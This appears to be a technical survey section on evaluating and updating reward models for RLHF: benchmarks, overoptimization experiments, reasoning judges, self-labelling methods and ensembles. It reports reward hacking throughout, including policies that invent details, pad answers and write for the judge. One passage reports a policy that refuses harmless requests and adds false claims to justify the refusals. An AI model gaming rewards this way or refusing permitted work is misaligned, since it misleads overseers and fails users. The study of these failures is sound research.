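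In five of the areas, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, which has only one wrong answer per prompt. The extra wrong answers alone could cause much of that drop. A model with a 90% chance of ranking the correct answer above any single wrong one would rank it above all three about 73% of the time, if its errors were independent.

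The benchmark includes questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one. The benchmark also checks whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones, which ordinary accuracy doesn't measure. A reward model that scored "red" far above "green" could have perfect accuracy and still teach a policy to always answer "red".

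A reward model's accuracy also depends on how well its training data matches the benchmark. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same Tulu model on two preference collections, Skywork and Tulu. The one trained on Skywork scored 93.7% on staying on topic and 62.9% on factual accuracy, while the one trained on Tulu scored 71.3% and 74.3%. Training on both collections gave a higher average score than training on either alone.

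### From the benchmark to best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Scores on RewardBench 2 predict best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests. They used each of 113 reward models to pick the best answer. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. They chose a fairly weak model to write the answers because stronger ones gave so many correct answers that the choice of reward model made less difference. The benchmark may therefore be less informative for developers whose language model is strong.

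For reinforcement learning, the same Tulu model was trained with PPO against 17 reward models. Each score in the table is an average percentage over several tests. Before PPO, the Tulu model scored 54.1 on the tests in the last column.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, training data includes the PPO prompts' source | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
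| Tulu base, deliberately reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu base, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified very bad reward models but did not help distinguish among the nine well-matched ones. Their benchmark scores differed by almost 19 points, but the policies trained with them differed by only 1.2, and the best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6 on the benchmark.

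The reward models built on Llama had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 answers, but training with them produced some of the worst policies. Two reward models used the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes through the data, but different base models. The one built on Llama scored 72.9 on the benchmark, and the policy trained with it reached 54.5, barely above its starting point. The one built on Tulu scored 67.9, and the policy trained with it reached 60.4. Malik and colleagues found that the gap remained when they used a weaker KL penalty.

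These base models are closely related. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training. The experiments covered only reward models that use the same tokenizer as the policy, so the results don't show what would happen with, for example, a Qwen-based reward model.

The two reward models trained only on Skywork data were used on unfamiliar prompts, and the resulting policies scored about 1.5 to 3 points below the average for the well-matched group. This qualifies the 2023 finding that prompt shift does little harm, because a reward model may remain fairly accurate on new prompts and still produce a weaker policy. However, the Skywork collection also contains different answers and labels, so the prompts may not be the only cause.

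### Why a high score may not carry over

Reward models built on Llama chose well among the Tulu model's own answers, so misjudging those answers can't be the only reason they did poorly with PPO. Best-of-16 only selects from answers that the starting model already writes. PPO changes the policy over many updates, and the reward model must then score answers that came from neither the benchmark nor the starting model. Errors on those answers affect the final policy but not the benchmark score.

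Training also depends on how far apart a reward model's scores are, which benchmark accuracy doesn't measure. Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Razin and colleagues that the spread of scores across a policy's answers affects how well the policy learns. If the answers to a prompt all score nearly the same, the policy has little to learn from, even if they are ranked correctly.

The benchmark's wrong answers may also be easier to recognise than a policy's real mistakes. For some prompts in the factual area, Malik and colleagues told a language model to insert subtle errors. They found that reward models detected these errors more easily than those that language models make on their own.

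Fein and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to style could explain part of the base-model effect. A reward model built on Tulu may give a small bonus to answers in Tulu's usual style, but most of the policy's answers will share that style, so the bonus largely cancels out when training compares them. With a reward model built on Llama, the policy could get higher rewards by moving towards Llama's style, even if its answers didn't improve. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

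The PPO experiment can't fully establish that the mismatch is the cause, because it used only one starting policy. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct might work poorly with PPO whatever policy they train. Training a Llama policy against both kinds of reward model would settle the question. If the mismatch is the cause, the Llama-based reward models should produce the better policy.

Malik and colleagues found that several other benchmarks also predicted PPO results poorly, including the original RewardBench, where the three Llama-based reward models had the highest scores of all 17. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers planning to use reinforcement learning to copy the data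 and training settings of a high-scoring reward model, but to train their own from the same base model as the policy.

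## When training moves the policy away from the reward model's data

Tests on fixed datasets, such as translated summaries or RewardBench 2, measure a reward model on answers chosen in advance. In training, the policy drifts towards answers that the reward model overrates, so these answers can become more common even if they are rare at the start.

### Why the top-scoring answer is usually overrated

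Suppose each answer's reward is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed around zero. Quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has one of 0.5. A randomly chosen answer has an average error of zero, but the answer with the highest reward does not. The best of 16 answers has an average reward of 1.97, made up of 1.58 of quality and 0.39 of error. The best of 1,000 has a reward of 3.62, made up of 2.90 of quality and 0.72 of error. In general,

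expected quality = reward × quality variance / (quality variance + error variance),

which here is four fifths of the reward.

This kind of error makes the reward too high, but true quality still rises as the reward rises. Quality usually falls only when the errors grow as optimization reaches more extreme answers. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better because that was true in its training data. Training can then push the policy to write answers so long that adding more text makes them worse.

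*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) connects both effects to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. It calls selecting on noise "regressional Goodhart" and failures on answers outside the reward model's training distribution "extremal Goodhart". The distinction isn't strict, because noise with a less well-behaved distribution than the one in this example can also make quality fall.

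### The gold reward experiment

Finding the point where true quality starts to fall requires labels at many stages of optimization, which would be expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the gold reward. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a policy against each small reward model, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold reward.

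In most cases the gold reward rose and then fell, while the training reward kept rising. The researchers described the gold reward R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. They set R to zero for the starting policy and fitted

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α determines how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β determines how quickly the gains erode. Both vary with the method and the reward model.

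The researchers found these formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

The rise and fall is better supported than its exact shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4 win rates as the gold measure. The formula fitted well, but so did a quadratic in d, which has the same form as the best-of-n formula.

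### A worked example with best-of-n

For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from n alone. Let u be the share of the starting policy's answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n × u^(n − 1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density. Since log u averages −1/n for the best of n, this gives

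KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For real policies this is an upper limit, because a policy can write the same answer more than once.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25.

| n | KL | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is at d = α/(2β) = 2, and its height is α²/(4β) = 1. Sixteen samples give 90% of the maximum gain, and reaching the peak takes about nine times as many. A developer who can't observe the gold reward would therefore lose little by stopping early. If a better reward model halved β, the peak would double in height and move to d = 4, or about 24 million samples, so in practice the developer would run out of computing power long before overoptimizing.

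The smooth curve is an average over many prompts, and the results for single prompts are much more erratic. Gao and colleagues show the answers that a 12-million-parameter reward model picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 was "A sponge", with a training reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a training reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold reward of 0.55. The gold reward model scored the pothole answer higher than the riddle's usual answer, so its scores can be wrong too.

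### Reward model size, data and policy size

With the amount of data fixed, larger reward models had a smaller β under both methods. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with size, so nearly all the benefit came from slower erosion. Under the formula, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and its height is βd. If α is 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79.

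Training the reward model on more comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, though the coefficients didn't follow a simple formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but training four times on the same 2,000 didn't.

A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better. Both reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between training reward and gold reward was almost the same. This comparison covers only two policy sizes, both from the GPT-3 family, so it is weak evidence about today's much more capable models.

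Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n for the same gain, so the same KL divergence reflects different amounts of optimization under the two methods. The results were more alike when they compared the methods at equal training reward, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

### How much optimization the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for the missing formula for data. They model gold rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a developer has M comparisons and lets the policy move by a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in gold reward is at most

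σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. K limits the gain because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't concentrate on rare, excellent answers. The data limits it because M comparisons carry information about at most 2M responses, and the best of N normal draws rises only with the square root of log N. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by just 37%. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in proportion to log(pM).

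Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and the reward models they trained had 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest of these, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained only 57%. The difference between the first two is not meaningful, so the evidence for sharply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact square-root formula. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates the ideal KL-penalised policy, but did not train a policy or use human preferences.

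The theory also helps explain what goes wrong when gold reward falls. In Aouad and colleagues' proof, the learned reward for a response is its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so a response that the comparisons give no information about gets an average score. Optimizing this reward further can stop helping, but it can't lower the expected gold reward. A falling gold reward therefore suggests that real reward models give some unfamiliar responses high scores when the data supports only average ones.

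### A plateau instead of a fall

The gold reward doesn't always fall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama policies against Qwen and Llama reward models, with a KL penalty. The training data for both reward models came from the same pool of comparisons. With equal amounts of data, the Qwen reward model was clearly more accurate, so they trained it on only 3,000 pairs to match the Llama model's accuracy. Both then ranked 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly. The gold reward was the average of two larger reward models' scores.

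The researchers measured the share of the training reward's gain that the gold reward didn't match:

unmatched share = 1 − (gain in gold reward / gain in training reward).

If the training reward rises by 2 standard deviations and the gold reward rises by 1.2, then 40% of the rise in training reward is unmatched. In one run, this unmatched share grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. The gold reward levelled off in these experiments and never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

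The table compares the policies before and after training. Its last two columns come from separate tests, one with ordinary factual questions and the other with questions about studies, towns and companies that don't exist.

| Policy | Reward model | Unmatched share | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | none (before training) | – | 10% | 83% |
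| Llama | none (before training) | – | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 98% | 30% |

Two equally accurate reward models led to opposite failures. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident, specific answers, and policies trained with it invented details almost every time. Policies trained with the Llama reward model, which gave higher scores to answers that appeared diligent, often explained how to look up an answer without giving one. A developer would not have noticed these changes from the accuracy figure or the flat gold reward.

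Gold scores still fall clearly during training in recent systems. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which trained models on rewards based on lists of criteria, reports that on medical questions the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training reward climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

### Judges that reason before scoring

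These experiments leave open whether a judge that reasons before giving a score is harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller judges, built on Qwen3 models, on about 164,000 of its verdicts.

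The non-reasoning judges learned to output the gold judge's score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate its written reasoning as well as its score. They then trained with GRPO, using the reward

1 − (judge's score − gold judge's score)² / 81.

A score that was off by three points still received 0.89, so this reward penalized small errors only lightly. According to the researchers, the GRPO stage helped mainly by reducing badly formatted output.

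The researchers then used each judge to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. Periodically, both the training judge and the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually received the maximum training score of 9, but their gold scores rose and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak, much as larger reward models had in 2022. With the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, training scores also approached the maximum, but gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A reasoning judge with 1.7 billion parameters was too weak to prevent a decline in gold scores.

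The next table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set, alongside what happened in training. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Training judge | Agreement | Gold score during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rises, then collapses |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | also collapses |
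| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO without imitation | 86.0 | fails to stay high |
| 8B, medium-length reasoning (about 200 tokens) | 86.0 | mixed, below the full-length version |
| 8B, short reasoning (about 43 tokens) | 79.9 | falls more severely |

Judges' agreement with the gold judge on the fixed test set poorly predicted the results of training. The 14-billion-parameter judge with extra criteria agreed more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, but policies trained with the larger judge collapsed. The most successful judges had imitated long passages of the gold judge's reasoning.

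Liu, Yu and colleagues found that a KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse. They tried four strengths from 0.001 to 0.1 with the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge and a Llama policy, and saw similar overoptimization each time. Gao and colleagues had found that a penalty worked like early stopping and didn't improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence. Wang, Du and colleagues, by contrast, credit their penalty with the plateau, and the gold reward dropped further in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty. These findings are compatible if a penalty only limits how far the policy moves. It then prevents a fall if it stops the policy before the gold reward peaks, but the strength needed depends on the reward's scale and errors.

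### When the gold judge is wrong too

The rising gold scores were misleading. Liu, Yu and colleagues read 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that it had learned to write for the judge instead of the user. It consistently refused harmless requests and added false claims that made the refusals look correct, and the gold judge gave these answers high scores.

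The gold judge already had instructions to look for answers designed to win a high score and to rate them very poorly. The researchers revised the instructions several times to target this behavior, but the judge still missed it. A different judge, GPT-4.1, also wrongly favored such answers on Arena-Hard-V2, a public chat benchmark that compares pairs of answers. On creative writing, the 8-billion Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but a Llama policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge scored 86.2% on those. The Qwen policies didn't match these benchmark results.

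The gap between training reward and gold reward shows only the errors that the two judges do not share. Non-reasoning judges probably had weaknesses that the gold judge lacked, so the gap widened when the policies exploited them. A judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses, so an answer that fools one will often fool the other. This could explain why imitation mattered, although the researchers didn't test it directly. The results therefore show that reasoning judges can train policies that score well with the gold judge, but not that those policies are better for users.

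Gao and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. Their experiment left out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. They also warned that their formulas might fail once policies could manipulate a reward, which they thought the models of 2022 could not do. Such manipulation still doesn't always appear. Wang, Du and colleagues found no text addressed to the grader when they analyzed what their scalar reward models overrated. This may be because a scalar reward model has no written instructions for an answer to imitate or contradict, but the smaller policies and the KL penalty may also explain the difference.

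Using several gold models is safer than using one, but they can share errors. The two in the study by Wang, Du and colleagues come from the Skywork series, in which Fein and colleagues found position bias. Judges from two other model families agreed with their average on 85% to 87% of test pairs. This is good evidence that the gold scores are reliable for ordinary answers, but weaker evidence for answers that training has pushed to an extreme. Where possible, an exact check is a better gold measure. Otherwise, people need to read a sample of the final policy's answers, including some with the highest gold scores.

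### Errors present before training and errors that shift exposes

A fixed reward model gives the same answer the same score throughout training, so its error on that answer stays constant while the policy changes how often it writes it. In this invented example, the policy writes three kinds of answer.

| Kind of answer | Overrated by | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
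| Ordinary | 0 | 90% | 40% |
| Padded | 1 | 9% | 40% |
| With invented sources | 3 | 1% | 20% |

The average error rises from 0.12 to 1.00. A random sample of 100 answers taken before training would contain about nine padded ones, so the error on padded answers was already visible then. The same sample would have a 37% chance of containing no invented sources, so that error might be found only after the policy had shifted. Whether an error is found before training depends on how often it occurs and how many answers the developer checks.

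Small errors on the starting distribution can matter a great deal if the policy finds them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small policy on maths problems against seven judges that sometimes accepted worthless answers. Before training, they measured how often the policy wrote each of 14 kinds of worthless answer and how often each judge accepted them. Multiplying the two rates gives the expected rate of undeserved rewards. With 256 answers per step, a kind of worthless answer that the policy writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time yields about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step, compared with about 2.3 for one written 1% of the time and accepted 90% of the time.

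In all 12 main runs in which the policy exploited a flaw, it first exploited the one with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that flaw in only six. A test on the starting policy could find the errors that led to these failures. However, the researchers had to add the worthless answers to the policy's earlier training data because it almost never wrote them on its own. Policies without these additions exploited no flaws within 300 steps, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly such failures emerge naturally.

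Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a worthless answer may be the only one in its group to earn a reward. In GRPO, if only one answer in a group of eight is rewarded, it gets an advantage of about 2.6. If six are rewarded, each gets about 0.6. The same reward error therefore has a greater effect on prompts that the policy usually gets wrong.

A reward model's error can also be large without growing during training. Wang, Du and colleagues found that their training rewards scored answers that agreed with a user's mistaken suggestion about as highly as other answers, while the gold reward scored them much lower. Yet training barely changed the policies' tendency to follow such suggestions. An overrated answer becomes more common only if the training reward scores it above the alternatives.

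### Measurements that can tell them apart

The most direct test for distribution-shift bias is to collect new labels for answers from both the starting policy and the trained policy, using the same prompts and labellers. The reward model's errors on the starting policy's answers were there before training. If it is less accurate on the trained policy's answers, the shift may be the cause, or a better policy may write answers that are closer in quality and harder to rank. To find out which, a developer can train a second reward model on the same number of labels as the first, taken from the new set, and test both models on the remaining new labels. If the second does much better, the shift explains the difference. If both do equally badly, the pairs are probably hard for any reward model of that kind.

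Labels on another model's answers are a poor substitute for labels on the policy's own. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that reward models with high accuracy on other models' answers but low accuracy on the policy's own trained poor policies and tended to cause overoptimization. The choice of prompts also matters. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much worse predictor than accuracy on the training prompts of which reward model would train the best policy.

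A second test is to reweight the existing labels, which requires no new ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) periodically retrained the reward model on its original comparisons, giving more weight to answers that had become more likely under the current policy. This improved results on summarization and chat, which suggests that part of the original error came from the mismatch between the original answers and the current policy's answers. Reweighting can't reveal errors on kinds of answers that never appear in the original data, so there may still be a shift even if results don't improve.

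Comparing different amounts and methods of optimization can show when an error arises. In experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues, reward models already overrated answers from their own model family by 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations on the starting distribution, and choosing the best of 256 answers barely changed this. For the Qwen policy and Qwen reward model, elaborate formatting explained none of the unmatched reward in best-of-n, which can only select from the starting policy's answers. It explained 35% by the end of reinforcement learning, so training had taught the policy to exploit formatting.

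The shape of the gold curve is a weaker clue to whether a shift caused the damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two learned rewards in a small model where true quality is known exactly. Their largest errors are equal, but one overrates answers that are rare at first and the other overrates an answer that is already common. With the first reward, true quality rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 as optimization continues. With the second, it falls from the start. A rise followed by a fall doesn't prove that a shift caused the damage, because a real reward model can have both kinds of error, and early gains elsewhere can hide the harm from overrating a common answer.

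## Updating and recalibrating the reward during training

When a policy's answers drift away from those in its reward model's training data, a developer can update the reward model using the policy's new answers, lower the reward wherever it looks uncertain, or convert the reward into a calibrated probability and check that probability during training.

These methods differ in the new information they use. Collecting more human preferences provides new answers and new judgements, but takes time and money. The refresh methods below use new answers without new human judgements. Uncertainty methods usually compare several models fitted to the same old judgements. Calibration needs some labelled answers, and monitoring needs further labels on the current policy's answers.

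### Old labels and new answers

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, started from a symptom of drift. As reinforcement learning continued, their reward model gave increasingly similar scores to different answers to the same prompt. MetaRM tries to restore the differences, using only the original preference pairs and unlabelled answers from the current policy. Each update has four steps:

1. Measure how far apart the reward model scores the policy's answers to the same prompt.
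2. Temporarily move the reward model's weights in the direction that spreads those scores.
3. At the moved weights, calculate the gradient of the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on the old preference pairs.
4. Apply that gradient to the original weights.

Dou and colleagues argue that this gives more weight to old pairs that also help to separate the new answers. A simple case casts doubt on this explanation. Suppose one weight sets the score gap for both an old pair and a new pair, and the gap is 1. If step 2 widens it to 1.5, the slope of the Bradley–Terry loss shrinks from 0.27 to 0.18. The final update then widens the gap by about a third less than ordinary training would. The researchers did measure more varied scores after MetaRM, so the method may work for a different reason.

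They applied it over several rounds to a Llama 2 policy with 7 billion parameters. Human raters compared its answers to 100 prompts with those of the starting model. On helpfulness, the policy won 44% of comparisons after round one, 65% after round two, 69% after round three and 65% after round four. On summaries, its win rate peaked at 77% in round four and fell to 69% in round five. The learned reward was still rising in round four of the dialogue training, so the developer needed outside judgements to know when to stop.

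Wider score gaps are useful only if the better answer gets the higher score, and step 2 doesn't show which of the new answers is better. That information comes entirely from the old pairs.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses the same two ingredients differently. Its method, DIAL, adds a small network called a critic to the reward model. The critic learns to distinguish the reward model's internal representations of labelled answers from those of unlabelled answers. The reward model learns to make the two sets indistinguishable while still fitting the old preferences. If this succeeds, the features that separate good answers from bad in the labelled set may also separate them in the unlabelled set.

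The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance W, which is the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other. The researchers derive the bound

error on new answers ≤ error on labelled answers + (K/2) × W,

where K limits how sharply the reward can change between similar inputs. The bound doesn't account for similar answers being good in one set and bad in the other. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge a related danger. If the labelled task is to spot a vegetable among fruits and the new task is to spot a fruit among vegetables, the model could match fruits in one set with vegetables in the other. It would then learn to pick the wrong item.

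DIAL raised the average accuracy of a reward model trained on English preferences from 62.1% to 66.1% on Korean, Thai and Chinese translations. In a small reinforcement learning test, the researchers adapted the reward after every pass through 227 prompts, some of which should be refused and others that only sounded harmful. The policy improved faster than one trained with a fixed reward and did better on held-out prompts. The test measured whether the policy correctly complied or refused, so it provides little evidence about open-ended quality.

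### A reward model that learns from its own scores

In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) let the reward model itself label the policy's answers. Their method, SAVE, starts with a trained 3-billion-parameter scalar reward model from the Skywork series and adds a second output, the value head, which predicts the average reward the current policy will earn on a prompt. This prediction, V, is the anchor that separates good answers from bad.

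Each training step proceeds as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the reward model gives each a score R.
2. The method calculates R − V for each answer and drops answers too close to the anchor.
3. It labels the remaining answers good if R is above V and bad if R is below V. It skips any prompt that has only one kind.
4. It updates the reward model to push the good group above the anchor and the bad group below it.
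5. It moves the value head's prediction towards the average score of all 16 answers.
6. It rescores and refilters the same answers with the updated reward, then trains the policy on them.

For n good answers, the loss in step 4 is

good loss = −(1/n) × sum over good answers of log[exp(R) / (exp(V) + sum of exp(R) over good answers)],

and for the bad answers it is

bad loss = −log[exp(V) / (exp(V) + sum of exp(R) over bad answers)].

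With the default settings, an answer must initially score at least 1.10 above or below the anchor to pass the filter. The threshold falls to zero halfway through the 320 steps, after which every answer passes.

The anchor can keep SAVE from widening the reward gap between equally good answers. In one example, the policy wrote "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", which are equally correct and received rewards of 7.469 and 7.719. A simpler method that treats the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest as rejected would train the reward model to widen this gap. SAVE puts both answers in the good group because their rewards are above the anchor, 5.375, and its loss draws their scores slightly closer.

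### Can it correct its own mistake?

SAVE's labels come from the scores they are meant to improve. Suppose the reward model scores three answers to the question about slow-rising bread and overrates an invented study. The anchor is the average of the three scores, 1.67. The last two columns show how far the loss would push each score in a small step of size 1 if the scores could move independently.

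| Answer | Reward | Label from SAVE | Push at the start | Push after halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites an invented study | 3.0 | good | +0.21 | −0.11 |
| Suggests a warmer shelf | 2.0 | good | none (filtered out) | +0.27 |
| Gives the correct cause in one line | 0.0 | bad | −0.16 | −0.16 |

At the start, the filter keeps the invented study because its score is so extreme, and the update raises that score further. Later, the update narrows its lead over the helpful answer but still widens its lead over the correct one-line answer. No part of the loss indicates that the study doesn't exist.

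The scores share the reward model's weights, so they can't really move independently. Better-supported lessons from other prompts could therefore correct this error indirectly. The benchmark results suggest that some useful learning occurs. The table compares the original reward model with two alternatives, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average of six tests |
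|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.7% | 80.0% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
| More training on existing preferences | 75.3% | 80.6% | 70.0% | 76.4% |
| SAVE | 76.1% | 82.3% | 71.4% | 77.3% |

SAVE's gains are small, with about eight more correct verdicts on JudgeBench's 350 pairs. With the policy frozen, the average reached 76.5%, so about 0.8 of the 1.3-point gain depended on the policy changing. When self-labelling used the group's actual mean as the anchor instead of the learned prediction, the average fell to 68.6%, possibly because an actual mean almost always splits a group into good and bad answers, even if all 16 are equally good.

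The updated reward also trained somewhat better policies. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat test, the Qwen3 policy's length-corrected win rate against GPT-5.2 was 51.7% with the fixed reward and 53.3% with SAVE. A new policy trained from the start with the improved reward reached 54.2%. On the harder Arena-Hard test, the fixed reward lowered the policy's score from 31.9% to 30.2%, while SAVE raised it to 33.5%. GPT-4.1-mini judged both tests and no people rated the answers, so an error shared by the reward model and this judge could raise scores without improving the answers.

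Wang, Wu and colleagues support the method with a proof that training the policy exposes the reward model's weaknesses. The proof assumes that SAVE's loss rises with the reward model's true error. That assumption fails when the reward model is confidently wrong, because an answer that it overrates and scores far above the anchor can have a low loss.

An update without new human labels can therefore correct an error if the old labels contain the needed information but the reward model has used it poorly. The success of reweighting old comparisons in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* supports this. If the old labels never covered answers that cite invented studies, the update cannot reliably lower their scores. Having people check a few such answers would provide the missing information, which more self-labelling cannot.

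### Several reward models and their disagreements

Developers can also leave the reward's errors in place and trust it less where errors seem likely. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. An ensemble is a set of reward models, usually trained on the same preferences from different random starting points. If their scores for an answer differ widely, the developer lowers the answer's reward.

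Suppose three reward models give answer a scores of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and answer b scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 3.0. Answer b has the higher average, 1.2 to 1.0, but answer a has the higher minimum, 0.9 to 0.2. Answer a also scores higher if we subtract the standard deviation from the average, 0.92 to −0.08. Both of these conservative rules prevent one model's high score from deciding the result.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that ensembles almost always beat a single reward model. In best-of-n tests, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising disagreement between its models showed no overoptimization, while averaging the scores did when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With PPO, the first two methods reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it.

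Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preferences. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. These were almost equally accurate on familiar data, but two models from different pretrained copies chose different answers from the same 16 candidates more than half the time, for both summaries and helpful replies.

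Bradley–Terry scores have an arbitrary zero point, which is a problem when combining such models. If one model adds 5 to its score for every answer to a prompt, its score will never be the minimum. The researchers therefore added a training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each preference pair, which keeps the scores centred near zero.

Ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining seeds generalised better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single models. But policies still exploited errors shared by every member of an ensemble. Summaries became too short when the reward measured factual consistency and too long when it measured quality, and the assistant overused formulaic answer formats.

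### Why agreement can be misleading

Members trained on the same labels can learn the same false rule. If raters in the original data often preferred longer answers, a different random seed won't remove that pattern. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how shared errors limit an ensemble. If J models have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

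σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

If each model's error has a standard deviation σ of 1, averaging five models with uncorrelated errors reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.20. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the variance falls only to 0.68, about the same as averaging 1.5 independent models. Adding more models at that correlation can't lower it below 0.60.

Expected disagreement, measured as the variance of scores within the ensemble, falls from 0.80 to 0.32. The correlated ensemble therefore looks more certain even though it is less accurate. A rule that penalises disagreement would lower the reward least where the members make the same mistake.

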